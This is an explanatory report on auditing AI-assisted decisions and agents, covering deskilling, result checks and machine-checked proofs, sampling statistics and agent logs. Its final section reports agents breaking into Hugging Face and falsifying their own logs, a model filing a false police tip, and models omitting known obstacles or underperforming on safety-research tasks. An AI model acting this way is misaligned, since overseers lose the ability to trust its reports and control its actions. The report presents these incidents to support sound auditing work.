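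Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a computer simulation of 1,000 people. They programmed it so that people's skills grew with practice and could decline when they relied on AI. The simulation therefore shows how the measures behave under those assumptions, but provides no evidence that real people lose skill.

Simulated people who delegated everything ended up with almost no skill, yet their measured drift was close to zero. This is probably because the researchers calculated drift over the final part of the simulation, when there was little skill left to lose. A bank that began testing its officers five years after introducing an AI could miss the loss of skill in the same way, so it should measure their skill before introducing the AI and report the level of skill as well as the drift.

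### Which skills an auditor needs to keep

Losing a skill is not always a problem. Maier and colleagues point out that offloading can free attention for the main task and even improve memory for new material. An officer who no longer copies figures from tax returns might have more energy to ask why an applicant's income fell. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best choice.

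Delegating to AI seems to make work easier, but it saves less time than people expect. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,237 people and 24 fairly simple tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. Those who worked with AI found the tasks less effortful but were no faster overall, and took almost a minute longer per task than other participants had predicted. AI did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. An officer may therefore think that delegation frees a lot of time for checking when it mostly makes her work feel easier.

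AI can also help people learn. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch et al., 2026) describes an earlier study in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort during practice, but later wrote better letters unaided than people who got personal feedback from human editors. Studying a good example and then writing one's own letter is very different from sending a letter the AI wrote.

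An auditor can safely lose a skill only if she has another way to check the result. She doesn't need to calculate a debt-to-income ratio in her head, because a spreadsheet can repeat the calculation. But recalculating won't reveal that an explanation leaves out the freelance designer's parental leave. To notice that, the auditor has to know that a sudden drop in income needs explaining and where in the file to look for the reason. People learn this largely by working through files themselves.

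She also needs to be able to decide a sample of applications before seeing what the AI recommended, so that she has an independent judgment to compare it with. She doesn't have to be more accurate than the AI. An auditor who is right 70% of the time can catch many mistakes made by an AI that is right 80% of the time, if they tend to be wrong about different applications. Training auditors mainly on the AI's recommendations would therefore be risky, because they might learn to overlook the same things.

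A bank does not need to preserve these skills in every officer. It could keep a small group who regularly decide applications without the AI and let the other officers specialise in talking to customers. But it should then stop treating the other officers' signatures as a check on the AI.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Maier and colleagues tested two ways to discourage people from delegating too much to AI. They asked 704 adults in the UK to practise fractions and then take a test without help. Most could consult an AI assistant during practice, but it gave complete answers only on request. After each exercise, some received feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their own practice. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had requested more help. A further group received both the feedback and the reduced points.

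| Group | Exercises with a full answer requested | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Access to AI alone did no significant harm, perhaps because most people never asked for a complete answer. Feedback reduced requests for complete answers and improved test scores, but the evidence for the improvement is fairly weak. The result passed a one-sided significance test, although the range of plausible effects narrowly included zero. People who received feedback also scored about the same as people who practised without AI, so feedback may prevent a loss of learning more than it adds to learning.

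The points did not significantly change either outcome. They made people use the assistant less overall, and may have discouraged them from asking for useful hints as well as full answers. A bank that rewarded its officers for using AI less might have the same problem. In all the groups with AI, people who requested more full answers did worse on the test, but this is again only a correlation, and people who are bad at fractions have more reason to ask.

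Another approach is to make people plan before they delegate. Kewenig and colleagues asked 297 workers to write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, a randomly chosen group had to specify the brief's message, reader and goal, and then choose how to divide up the task, before the AI wrote a draft. Nobody was asked to do this for the second brief.

An AI judge rated the first group's briefs slightly higher on both tasks, by 0.09 and 0.07 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Human raters, who read a sample of 107 briefs, rated them higher by about 0.44 and 0.43 points. People who had planned also gave the AI clearer instructions on the second task, so some of the habit lasted after the prompts stopped, at least for the rest of the session.

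Three days later, the researchers asked participants what their briefs had been about. Of those who had planned, 65% could name the topic of the first brief, compared with 46% of those who had used an ordinary chatbot. Only about half of the participants answered this follow-up, so the figures are uncertain. Someone who could not remember what a decision was about could not explain it to a customer without rereading the file. The study did not test whether planning makes people better at finding errors.

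The first brief took 28 minutes with the planning prompts and 16 without them, and people who had planned found the work more demanding and the AI less helpful.

People may also delegate differently when they know they will have to manage alone later. Oertel and colleagues describe experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who stored information outside their heads did worse on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test in advance, the loss almost disappeared, even though they still had to store the information externally. Regular sessions with the AI switched off might have a similar effect on loan officers.

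None of these trials followed people for longer than three days, so they can't show what preserves an officer's skill over years of reviewing recommendations. A bank could test whether regular practice helps by having officers in randomly chosen branches decide a few applications each month without AI, then later testing their skills against those of officers in its other branches.

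## Checking results without following the reasoning

Recognising a correct answer often takes far less skill than finding one, so a loan officer who can no longer judge an application herself can still check some kinds of AI work. Someone who could never solve a hard Sudoku can confirm in a minute that a finished grid has every digit once in each row, column and box. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) uses Sudoku and jigsaws to introduce NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check. With such problems, a person can delegate nearly all the reasoning and still audit the result.

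Some claims about an answer are easier to check than others. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the map data could confirm its length of 855,597 units by adding up the distances. Confirming that no shorter route existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer. But by June 2003 researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better one would have saved less than 0.01%. The article recommends that systems report this kind of gap along with their answer. A delivery company could then decide whether the possible saving was worth a longer search.

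### Checking an answer directly

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with the AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns formulas that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch or shrink space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the formulas must be reversible, so two different inputs can never give the same output.

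The counterexample turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. A patient reader can check the rest by hand, or use the few lines of code in Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a proof checker.

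Finding the formulas was much harder. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains that more than 1,300 equations must hold at once for the determinant to be constant, while a typical polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search was therefore very unlikely to succeed.

The counterexample came without an explanation. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains why it contains the terms it does, but not why those terms have their particular coefficients. Tao's post builds the formulas from the multiplication of simpler polynomials, but for one crucial step he has only a calculation, not a fully satisfying geometric reason. Mathematicians could know the conjecture was false without these explanations.

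A direct check can also settle a historical question. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help to secure much of the web. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the "seed" numbers for them without showing where they came from, and some people suspected it had chosen the seeds to give itself a secret way in. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), an internal Claude model took less than half an hour to find that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the computer's clock time.

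To check this for the widely used curve P-256, a person starts the generator with a particular time on 16 August 1997, lets it produce 1,842 candidate seeds and compares the last one with the published seed. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports that the method reproduces all 160 bits of the seeds. Coincidence can't explain the match, because trying every second of the 1990s, with 10,000 candidates for each, would produce only about 3 trillion of the roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer in 2023, reproduced the result.

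Claude noticed a telltale pattern of zeros in several seeds and used a specialised algorithm to reconstruct the generator's internal state. Nobody has to follow those steps to run the check. Before this, the best available explanation came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who reportedly made the seeds. He said he had derived them from a joke sentence. His account of his own work turned out to be wrong and Claude's answer turned out to be right, but the check would have worked the same way whoever had proposed the answer.

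The match shows where the seeds came from but not what the NSA intended. In principle, someone could have run the generator from many starting times and kept a curve with a hidden weakness. Anthropic concludes only that a backdoor is now much less likely, and it could not explain the seed of another curve, B-163.

The officer can also check parts of a loan file directly, by adding up the debts again, comparing the stated income with a tax return and confirming that the applicant has been in her job for the required time. Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help only when they allow verification is in effect a recommendation to turn as much of a decision as possible into checks like these.

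### Proofs that a machine checks

No single example can show that something is impossible. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, a claim about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. For a square table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each combines more than two quintillion products. The determinant has a well-known shortcut. Valiant's conjecture implies that the permanent has no comparable one, so a proof would have to rule out even shortcuts that nobody has thought of yet.

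Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture on 23 November 2026. Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's Lean version, which has about 73,000 lines.

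Lean uses a large program to translate a proof into very small logical steps. A small program, called the kernel, then checks each step against fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and a few basic assumptions, called axioms. This holds however long the proof is, and whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote it.

In November 2026, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof is far too long for anyone to read, so he published about 17 million lines of Lean instead. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it.

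The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* goes through them for the Riemann hypothesis:

1. Is the statement the right one? The definition was already in Mathlib. It fits on one line, and Alpöge did not write it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it.
3. Does it prove exactly that statement? A separate tool compared the two and found that it did.
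4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Lean's kernel has had bugs, but several kernels accepted the proof, and a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another written separately.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without that restriction, someone could add the desired conclusion as an extra axiom and "prove" it in one line. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checkers also worked from an exported copy of the proof that could not run code, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with the check.

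Software can answer the last three questions almost entirely, but a person has to answer the one about the statement. Suppose someone formalising Valiant's conjecture defined a "small" calculation so badly that no calculation could count as small. Lean would accept a very short proof that no small calculation produces the permanent. The proof would be valid, but we would learn nothing about permanents from it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes a valid proof of the wrong statement as worse than no proof, presumably because people will trust it. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* notes that passing Lean's checks does not guarantee that the formal statements match those in the accompanying paper. A reader therefore has to study the final statement and every definition it depends on, but can skip the rest of the 73,000 lines.

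Even this reduced reading can be hard work. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to verify a result in its own field. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the definitions and statements took more human effort than anything else. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, so the staff spent most of their time revising them until an auditor could follow every line.

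The alternative, careful reading by experts, is less reliable than it sounds. After Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 about the densest way to stack spheres, twelve referees spent four years on it and were 99% sure it was right. Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer, which took until 2014. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems. According to a presentation by the Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified Scholze's proof without fully understanding it.

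### Whether a solution without understanding is worth having

On 11 September 2026, days after OpenAI announced that a model had solved another famous problem, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) on Tao's blog and elsewhere. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

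In the declaration, translated in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, the medallists argue that famous problems were useful because a solution was a sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying. If an AI produces the solution and nobody learns from it, the problem no longer serves that purpose. The medallists also worry about students, who work on problems to become able to ask new questions.

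Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but replies that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has changed many times. The proof of one major theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, takes up thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in a similar way.

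The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because the people who wrote each part of the classification understood it at the time, whereas Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before mastering a great deal of the mathematics around it. Still, understanding can come later. Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample appeared a day after the announcement, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of the methods in the Riemann proof. Explaining 17 million lines will presumably take much longer than explaining three formulas.

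None of this casts doubt on the theorems. A proof that nobody understands is as good as any other for an auditor who only needs to know whether the result is correct. But someone has to notice when a definition is wrong, and mathematicians learn to do that largely by solving problems themselves. If AI solves the problems instead, fewer people may learn to catch wrong definitions, so the medallists' worry about students applies to auditing too.

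### Testing a sample of outcomes

Nobody can write down exactly what makes someone a good borrower. For decisions like whether to approve a loan, an auditor can still ignore the reasoning and count how often the system is right. She needs a random sample of cases and a trustworthy way to find out the correct answer to each.

Suppose she checks n cases and finds no errors. If the system gets a share p of all cases wrong, the chance that a single case is right is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. She wants the error rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

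(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, an auditor who finds no errors in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, at most about one sample of 300 in twenty would contain no errors. A single error in the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

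The rule requires no knowledge of how the system works, which makes it useful for auditing black boxes. Checking for moderate error rates is also quick. At ten minutes a case, 300 cases take 50 hours. But rare harms require far more checking. To show that a disastrous mistake happens less than once in 100,000 cases, the auditor would need 300,000 cases without one, which would take about thirty years of full-time work. If a system makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 cases, a test of 300 cases has a 97% chance of missing it, yet the system would make about a hundred such mistakes a year if it handled a million cases.

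The result also applies only to the kind of cases in the sample. A bank that tested its model on applications from a year of low unemployment has not tested it on applications from a recession. Applicants may also learn which answers help their applications and change how they fill in the form. If the bank replaces the model with a new version, the auditor has to start again, because the 300 clean cases tested only the old one.

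Lenders also learn outcomes late for the applicants they accept and never for those they refuse. By the time a borrower finishes repaying a five-year loan, the bank will probably have replaced the model. Suppose a bank accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants and all 700 repay. It may have been right to refuse the other 300, or all of them might have repaid too, so anywhere from 0 to 30% of its decisions could have been wrong. To narrow that range much, the bank would have to make test loans to some of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

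A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If 2% of applicants have recently returned from parental leave, as the freelance designer has, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them. If the model is right about all six, that rules out only error rates above about 39% for the group (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small sample). Even if the bank knew that the model's overall error rate was 1%, all the errors could fall on people returning from leave, in which case the model would be wrong about half of them.

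The auditor could fix this by sampling 300 people from that group alone. But the designer is also self-employed, has particular debts and lives in a particular place, and nobody can collect a separate sample for every combination of traits. Even if the error rate for people like her were very low, she could not tell from it whether her own refusal was one of the errors.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

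If checking takes too many hours, a bank may want to delegate it to an AI as well. There is evidence that this can work, at least for software. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a language model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring AI errors, evaluators preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases, and the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Models have since become much better at both writing and criticising code.

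Mathematicians are starting to use AI reviewers routinely. In the Tau Ceti project, which the Lean FRO describes in its roadmap, mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge every contribution against published criteria. Lean's kernel already checks the logic, so AI reviewers are most useful for judging what the kernel can't check, such as whether a definition is sensible.

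The main weakness of AI reviewers is that they may make the same mistakes as the AI they are reviewing. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 loan recommendations and an AI reviewer catches 80 of them. If a second reviewer also catches 80% of errors, and its misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, only 4 errors remain. If it misses exactly the same errors as the first, it catches nothing new and 20 remain.

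Language models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share some errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of many models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A bank therefore can't assume that buying its reviewer from another supplier makes the review independent. It could test this by planting errors in old files and counting how many both systems miss.

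The Lean community reduces the same risk by using kernels written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers for the Riemann proof have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint, but no AI reviewer has a comparable guarantee.

An AI reviewer is safer when a person can confirm what it reports. If it reports that page 14 of the designer's file mentions parental leave and the recommendation does not, the officer can look at page 14. A false alarm takes her a minute to check. If the reviewer reports no problem, it may have missed one. To judge how much to rely on that result, she needs to know how many planted errors it usually finds.

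### Which decisions allow which checks

Most real decisions combine parts that someone can check in different ways.

| Decision | Direct check | Machine-checked proof | Testing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Run it on chosen inputs | Possible for any property that someone can state exactly | Usually fast, with many cases |
| Loan approval | Income, debts and written lending rules | Only that a program applies the written rules | Slow, and missing for refused applicants |
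| Diagnosis | Sometimes, with a further test | Not for the diagnosis itself | Possible, but missed illness may surface late |
| Sentencing | Criminal record and legal limits | Only that a program applies the written rules | Partial, and only for the risk of reoffending |

Software allows the most delegation, since all three checks can apply to the same program. But even a proof covers only what somebody thought to specify. For a program that compresses files, an obvious requirement is that decompressing a file gives back the original. A program that simply copies each file would meet that requirement. The people who order software therefore still have to read the specification and try the program.

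A bank can check the facts and arithmetic behind every loan decision, and later test how well the loans it approved turned out. Neither check directly tests how the AI weighed an unusual circumstance, such as a year of low income. A radiologist has one advantage over the bank, because a biopsy can often show within days whether a suspicious growth is cancer. But patients the AI clears rarely have a biopsy, so a hospital has to follow them for months or years to learn how many cancers the AI misses.

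Sentencing allows the least checking of this kind. A court can confirm a defendant's record and verify that the sentence is within the legal limits. It can compare predictions of reoffending with later arrests, but some crimes don't lead to an arrest, and a person in prison has little chance to show that he would have stayed out of trouble. A sentence also depends on what the offence deserves, and no later event can show whether the judge got that right. Anyone who wants to challenge that part of a sentence has to examine the reasons for it.

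## Auditing AI agents that take many steps

A bank that asks a language model whether to approve a loan gets one answer, which an officer can compare with the applicant's file. If the bank hands a freelance designer's whole application to an AI agent, the agent might fetch her bank statements, query a credit register, email her about a missing document, calculate her income, write a memo and send her the decision. An auditor then has to examine a sequence of plans, messages and tool calls, which are the agent's requests to other software.

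Suppose that at step 14 the agent asks for the designer's latest tax return, gets an error message, and uses the return from her year of parental leave instead. Every later step can be correct, and nothing in the memo will look wrong. An agent has many chances to make errors like this in a long task. If each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, a 1,000-step task has a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Many of these errors will be harmless, but somebody has to identify the harmful ones.

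### More actions than anyone can read

Suppose the agent takes one action every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, and an officer needs two minutes to understand each action and judge whether it was right. She can review 30 an hour, so the bank would need twelve officers to keep up with one agent.

She could read a random 5% of the actions instead, which would take her 36 minutes for each hour of the agent's work. That is a reasonable way to estimate how often the agent makes common mistakes. But if a task contains a single harmful action, she has only a 5% chance of seeing it.

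The bank could also have the agent ask permission before doing anything consequential, such as sending a letter. If 18 of its 360 actions an hour need approval, they will again take 36 minutes to review properly, so an officer with two agents will have 72 minutes of reviewing to do every hour. Nearly all the requests will be fine. If one in 500 is a mistake, an officer supervising a single agent will see one about every 28 hours, and she could approve every request unread and be right 99.8% of the time.

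### How supervising agents wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. Part of the problem is that the supervisor is usually also the user, so every careful check delays a task she wants to finish. After enough approval requests, she stops paying close attention to what she approves, which is known as approval fatigue.

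People also look for shortcuts, such as reading an agent's plan instead of the list of its actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. A plan is much quicker to read, but the agent writes it before it acts. In the designer's case, the plan would include checking her latest tax return, which the agent did try to do, but the plan couldn't show whether the check succeeded.

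According to the paper, people who only approve things gradually lose the skill to judge them, as in Bainbridge's irony of automation. Training could make this worse, because developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training on those approvals will produce more such summaries, even if nobody intends it, and the next supervisor will find it even harder to notice a problem.

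The argument is most convincing on volume and routine approval, where simple arithmetic supports most of it. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker, because it comes largely from studies of other uses of automation and AI and from users' self-reports. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility.

The paper also answers three opposing views. One is that users will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These points show that supervising agents is harder than using a search engine, but people may still get better at it.

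Others think that clearer explanations and fuller logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired reader may not study a better log any more carefully, and that no interface can make up for the fatigue of a long shift spent approving requests. The remaining view is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have trained AI systems to act reliably as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown that this is possible, and that training on the preferences of worn-out supervisors could teach the wrong behaviour. The incidents described below support the first point.

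Many of their remedies don't depend on how alert the supervisor is at a given moment. An organisation can limit what an agent may do without permission, rotate supervisors, and choose supervisors who gain nothing from an approval. It can also test supervisors by planting known errors. If a bank plants 20 errors in a month's requests and the officer approves 15 of them, her other approvals are weak evidence that the agent's actions were right. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to rate their staff.

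Another remedy is to let the agent finish a unit of work and then show the supervisor all its changes together. The officer would review one set of changes instead of 360 actions. But a list of changes wouldn't show that the agent failed to open a document, so the bank also needs a record of the agent's steps.

### What a usable record contains

A record is useful if someone who wasn't there can use it to reconstruct what happened. Reconstructing what an agent did requires at least six things, and each leaves some question unanswered.

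| In the record | What an auditor can establish | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and instructions | What information the agent had and what people had told it to do | Whether it took all of this into account |
| Model version and settings | Which system did the work | How it would behave in a rerun, unless the owner has kept the model |
| Permissions | What the agent was allowed to reach, and who allowed it | Whether it found another way in |
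| Actions and their results, with times | What it did and in what order | Whether each action was right, and what followed from it elsewhere |
| Stated reasons | What it wrote about its aims | Whether those reasons are complete or true |
| Human approvals | Who agreed to what, and when | Whether that person read the request |

With such a record, an auditor of the designer's loan can find the error message at step 14, see that the agent continued with the wrong tax return, and check whether anyone approved that. She can also run a counterfactual test to see whether the missing document mattered, by rerunning the agent from step 14 several times with the right return and several times with the old one.

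### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and full chain of thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents left for each other on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

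The investigators used these records to work out that about 1,200 agents used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They dated the first message on the main board to 8 July and the main attack to 11 July. They also concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, and that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The motive would have been much less clear from the actions alone, because an agent might break into the same place for either purpose.

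With two sets of records, the investigators could also test whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it because many had small gaps. A bank could run a similar check by picking letters its customers have received and looking for each one in the agent's log.

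The choice of transcripts mattered too. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents used the board but stayed out of the attack. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had interacted with the board.

Even then the records had serious limits. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the agent had falsified part of the record to show a different command from the one it had run. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Any organisation that uses agents should therefore have separate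 software write the log and store it where the agents can't change it.

The investigators also couldn't rerun events with the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't access it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out experiments that would show what made the agents join in.

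The largest limit was the amount of text. METR says most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, which would take one person more than thirty years of full-time work to read. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model.

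These analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One reported that an agent had tried to slip harmful code into a Hugging Face project under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The number of messages is fairly easy to confirm, but the account of the agents' motives depends more on excerpts that another AI selected.

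### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

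The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip, but then found it in their records. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

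Establishing this took both organisations' records. Anthropic's transcript contained the model's instructions and the text it submitted, but only the police could find out what happened to the tip afterwards. The model's purpose is less certain. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but Search Engine Journal notes that the company may revise this view as its analysis continues.

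The transcript was useful only once someone looked for the tip, which would have been easy to miss. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, so a program that searched for broken instructions might well have passed over the tip. In another test, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. A program could catch that as it happens by comparing the instruction with the action.

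Searching transcripts afterwards is a huge job. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes an Anthropic review of other incidents, in which models had reached the open internet by mistake. A person reading one transcript per second, day and night, would need fifteen years to read all 481 million. Only software can search that many, and it finds what its designers thought to look for.

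Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials said, on the day Anthropic published its report, they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents. Faster notification would have helped the Philadelphia police only a little, because Anthropic itself did not know until 72 of the 81 days had passed.

### What agents leave out of their own reports

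Since nobody can read everything an agent does, most people rely on the summary it writes at the end. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models' system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes these obstacles as "known", so the models left them out despite knowing about them. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so an agent can behave better while reporting on its work less fully.

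Earlier models had related problems. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, partly because the model did not always accurately disclose what it had and had not done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself, according to OpenAI research quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. When OpenAI presented coding tasks as safety research, the model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria, compared with about 16% on matching tasks presented as work on AI capabilities. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which researchers had noticed the behaviour. One researcher said that they had no evidence it was strategic, and suggested that the model may have been uneasy about the tasks and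 unwilling to refuse openly.

An auditor can detect many omissions without reading the whole record because a missing file, for example, normally leaves an error message in the log. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw action logs. Software can do part of this by listing every failed action that a summary omits. If nine of the designer's 360 steps failed, including the one involving the tax return, an officer could review those nine in 18 minutes, whereas reviewing all 360 would take her twelve hours.

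Detecting invented obstacles takes more work, because the auditor has to try the supposedly blocked step herself or have another system try it. An organisation can also test its agents in advance, for example by asking for a summary of a file that it has deliberately deleted. An honest agent should report that it can't find the file.

### What outside auditors need to see

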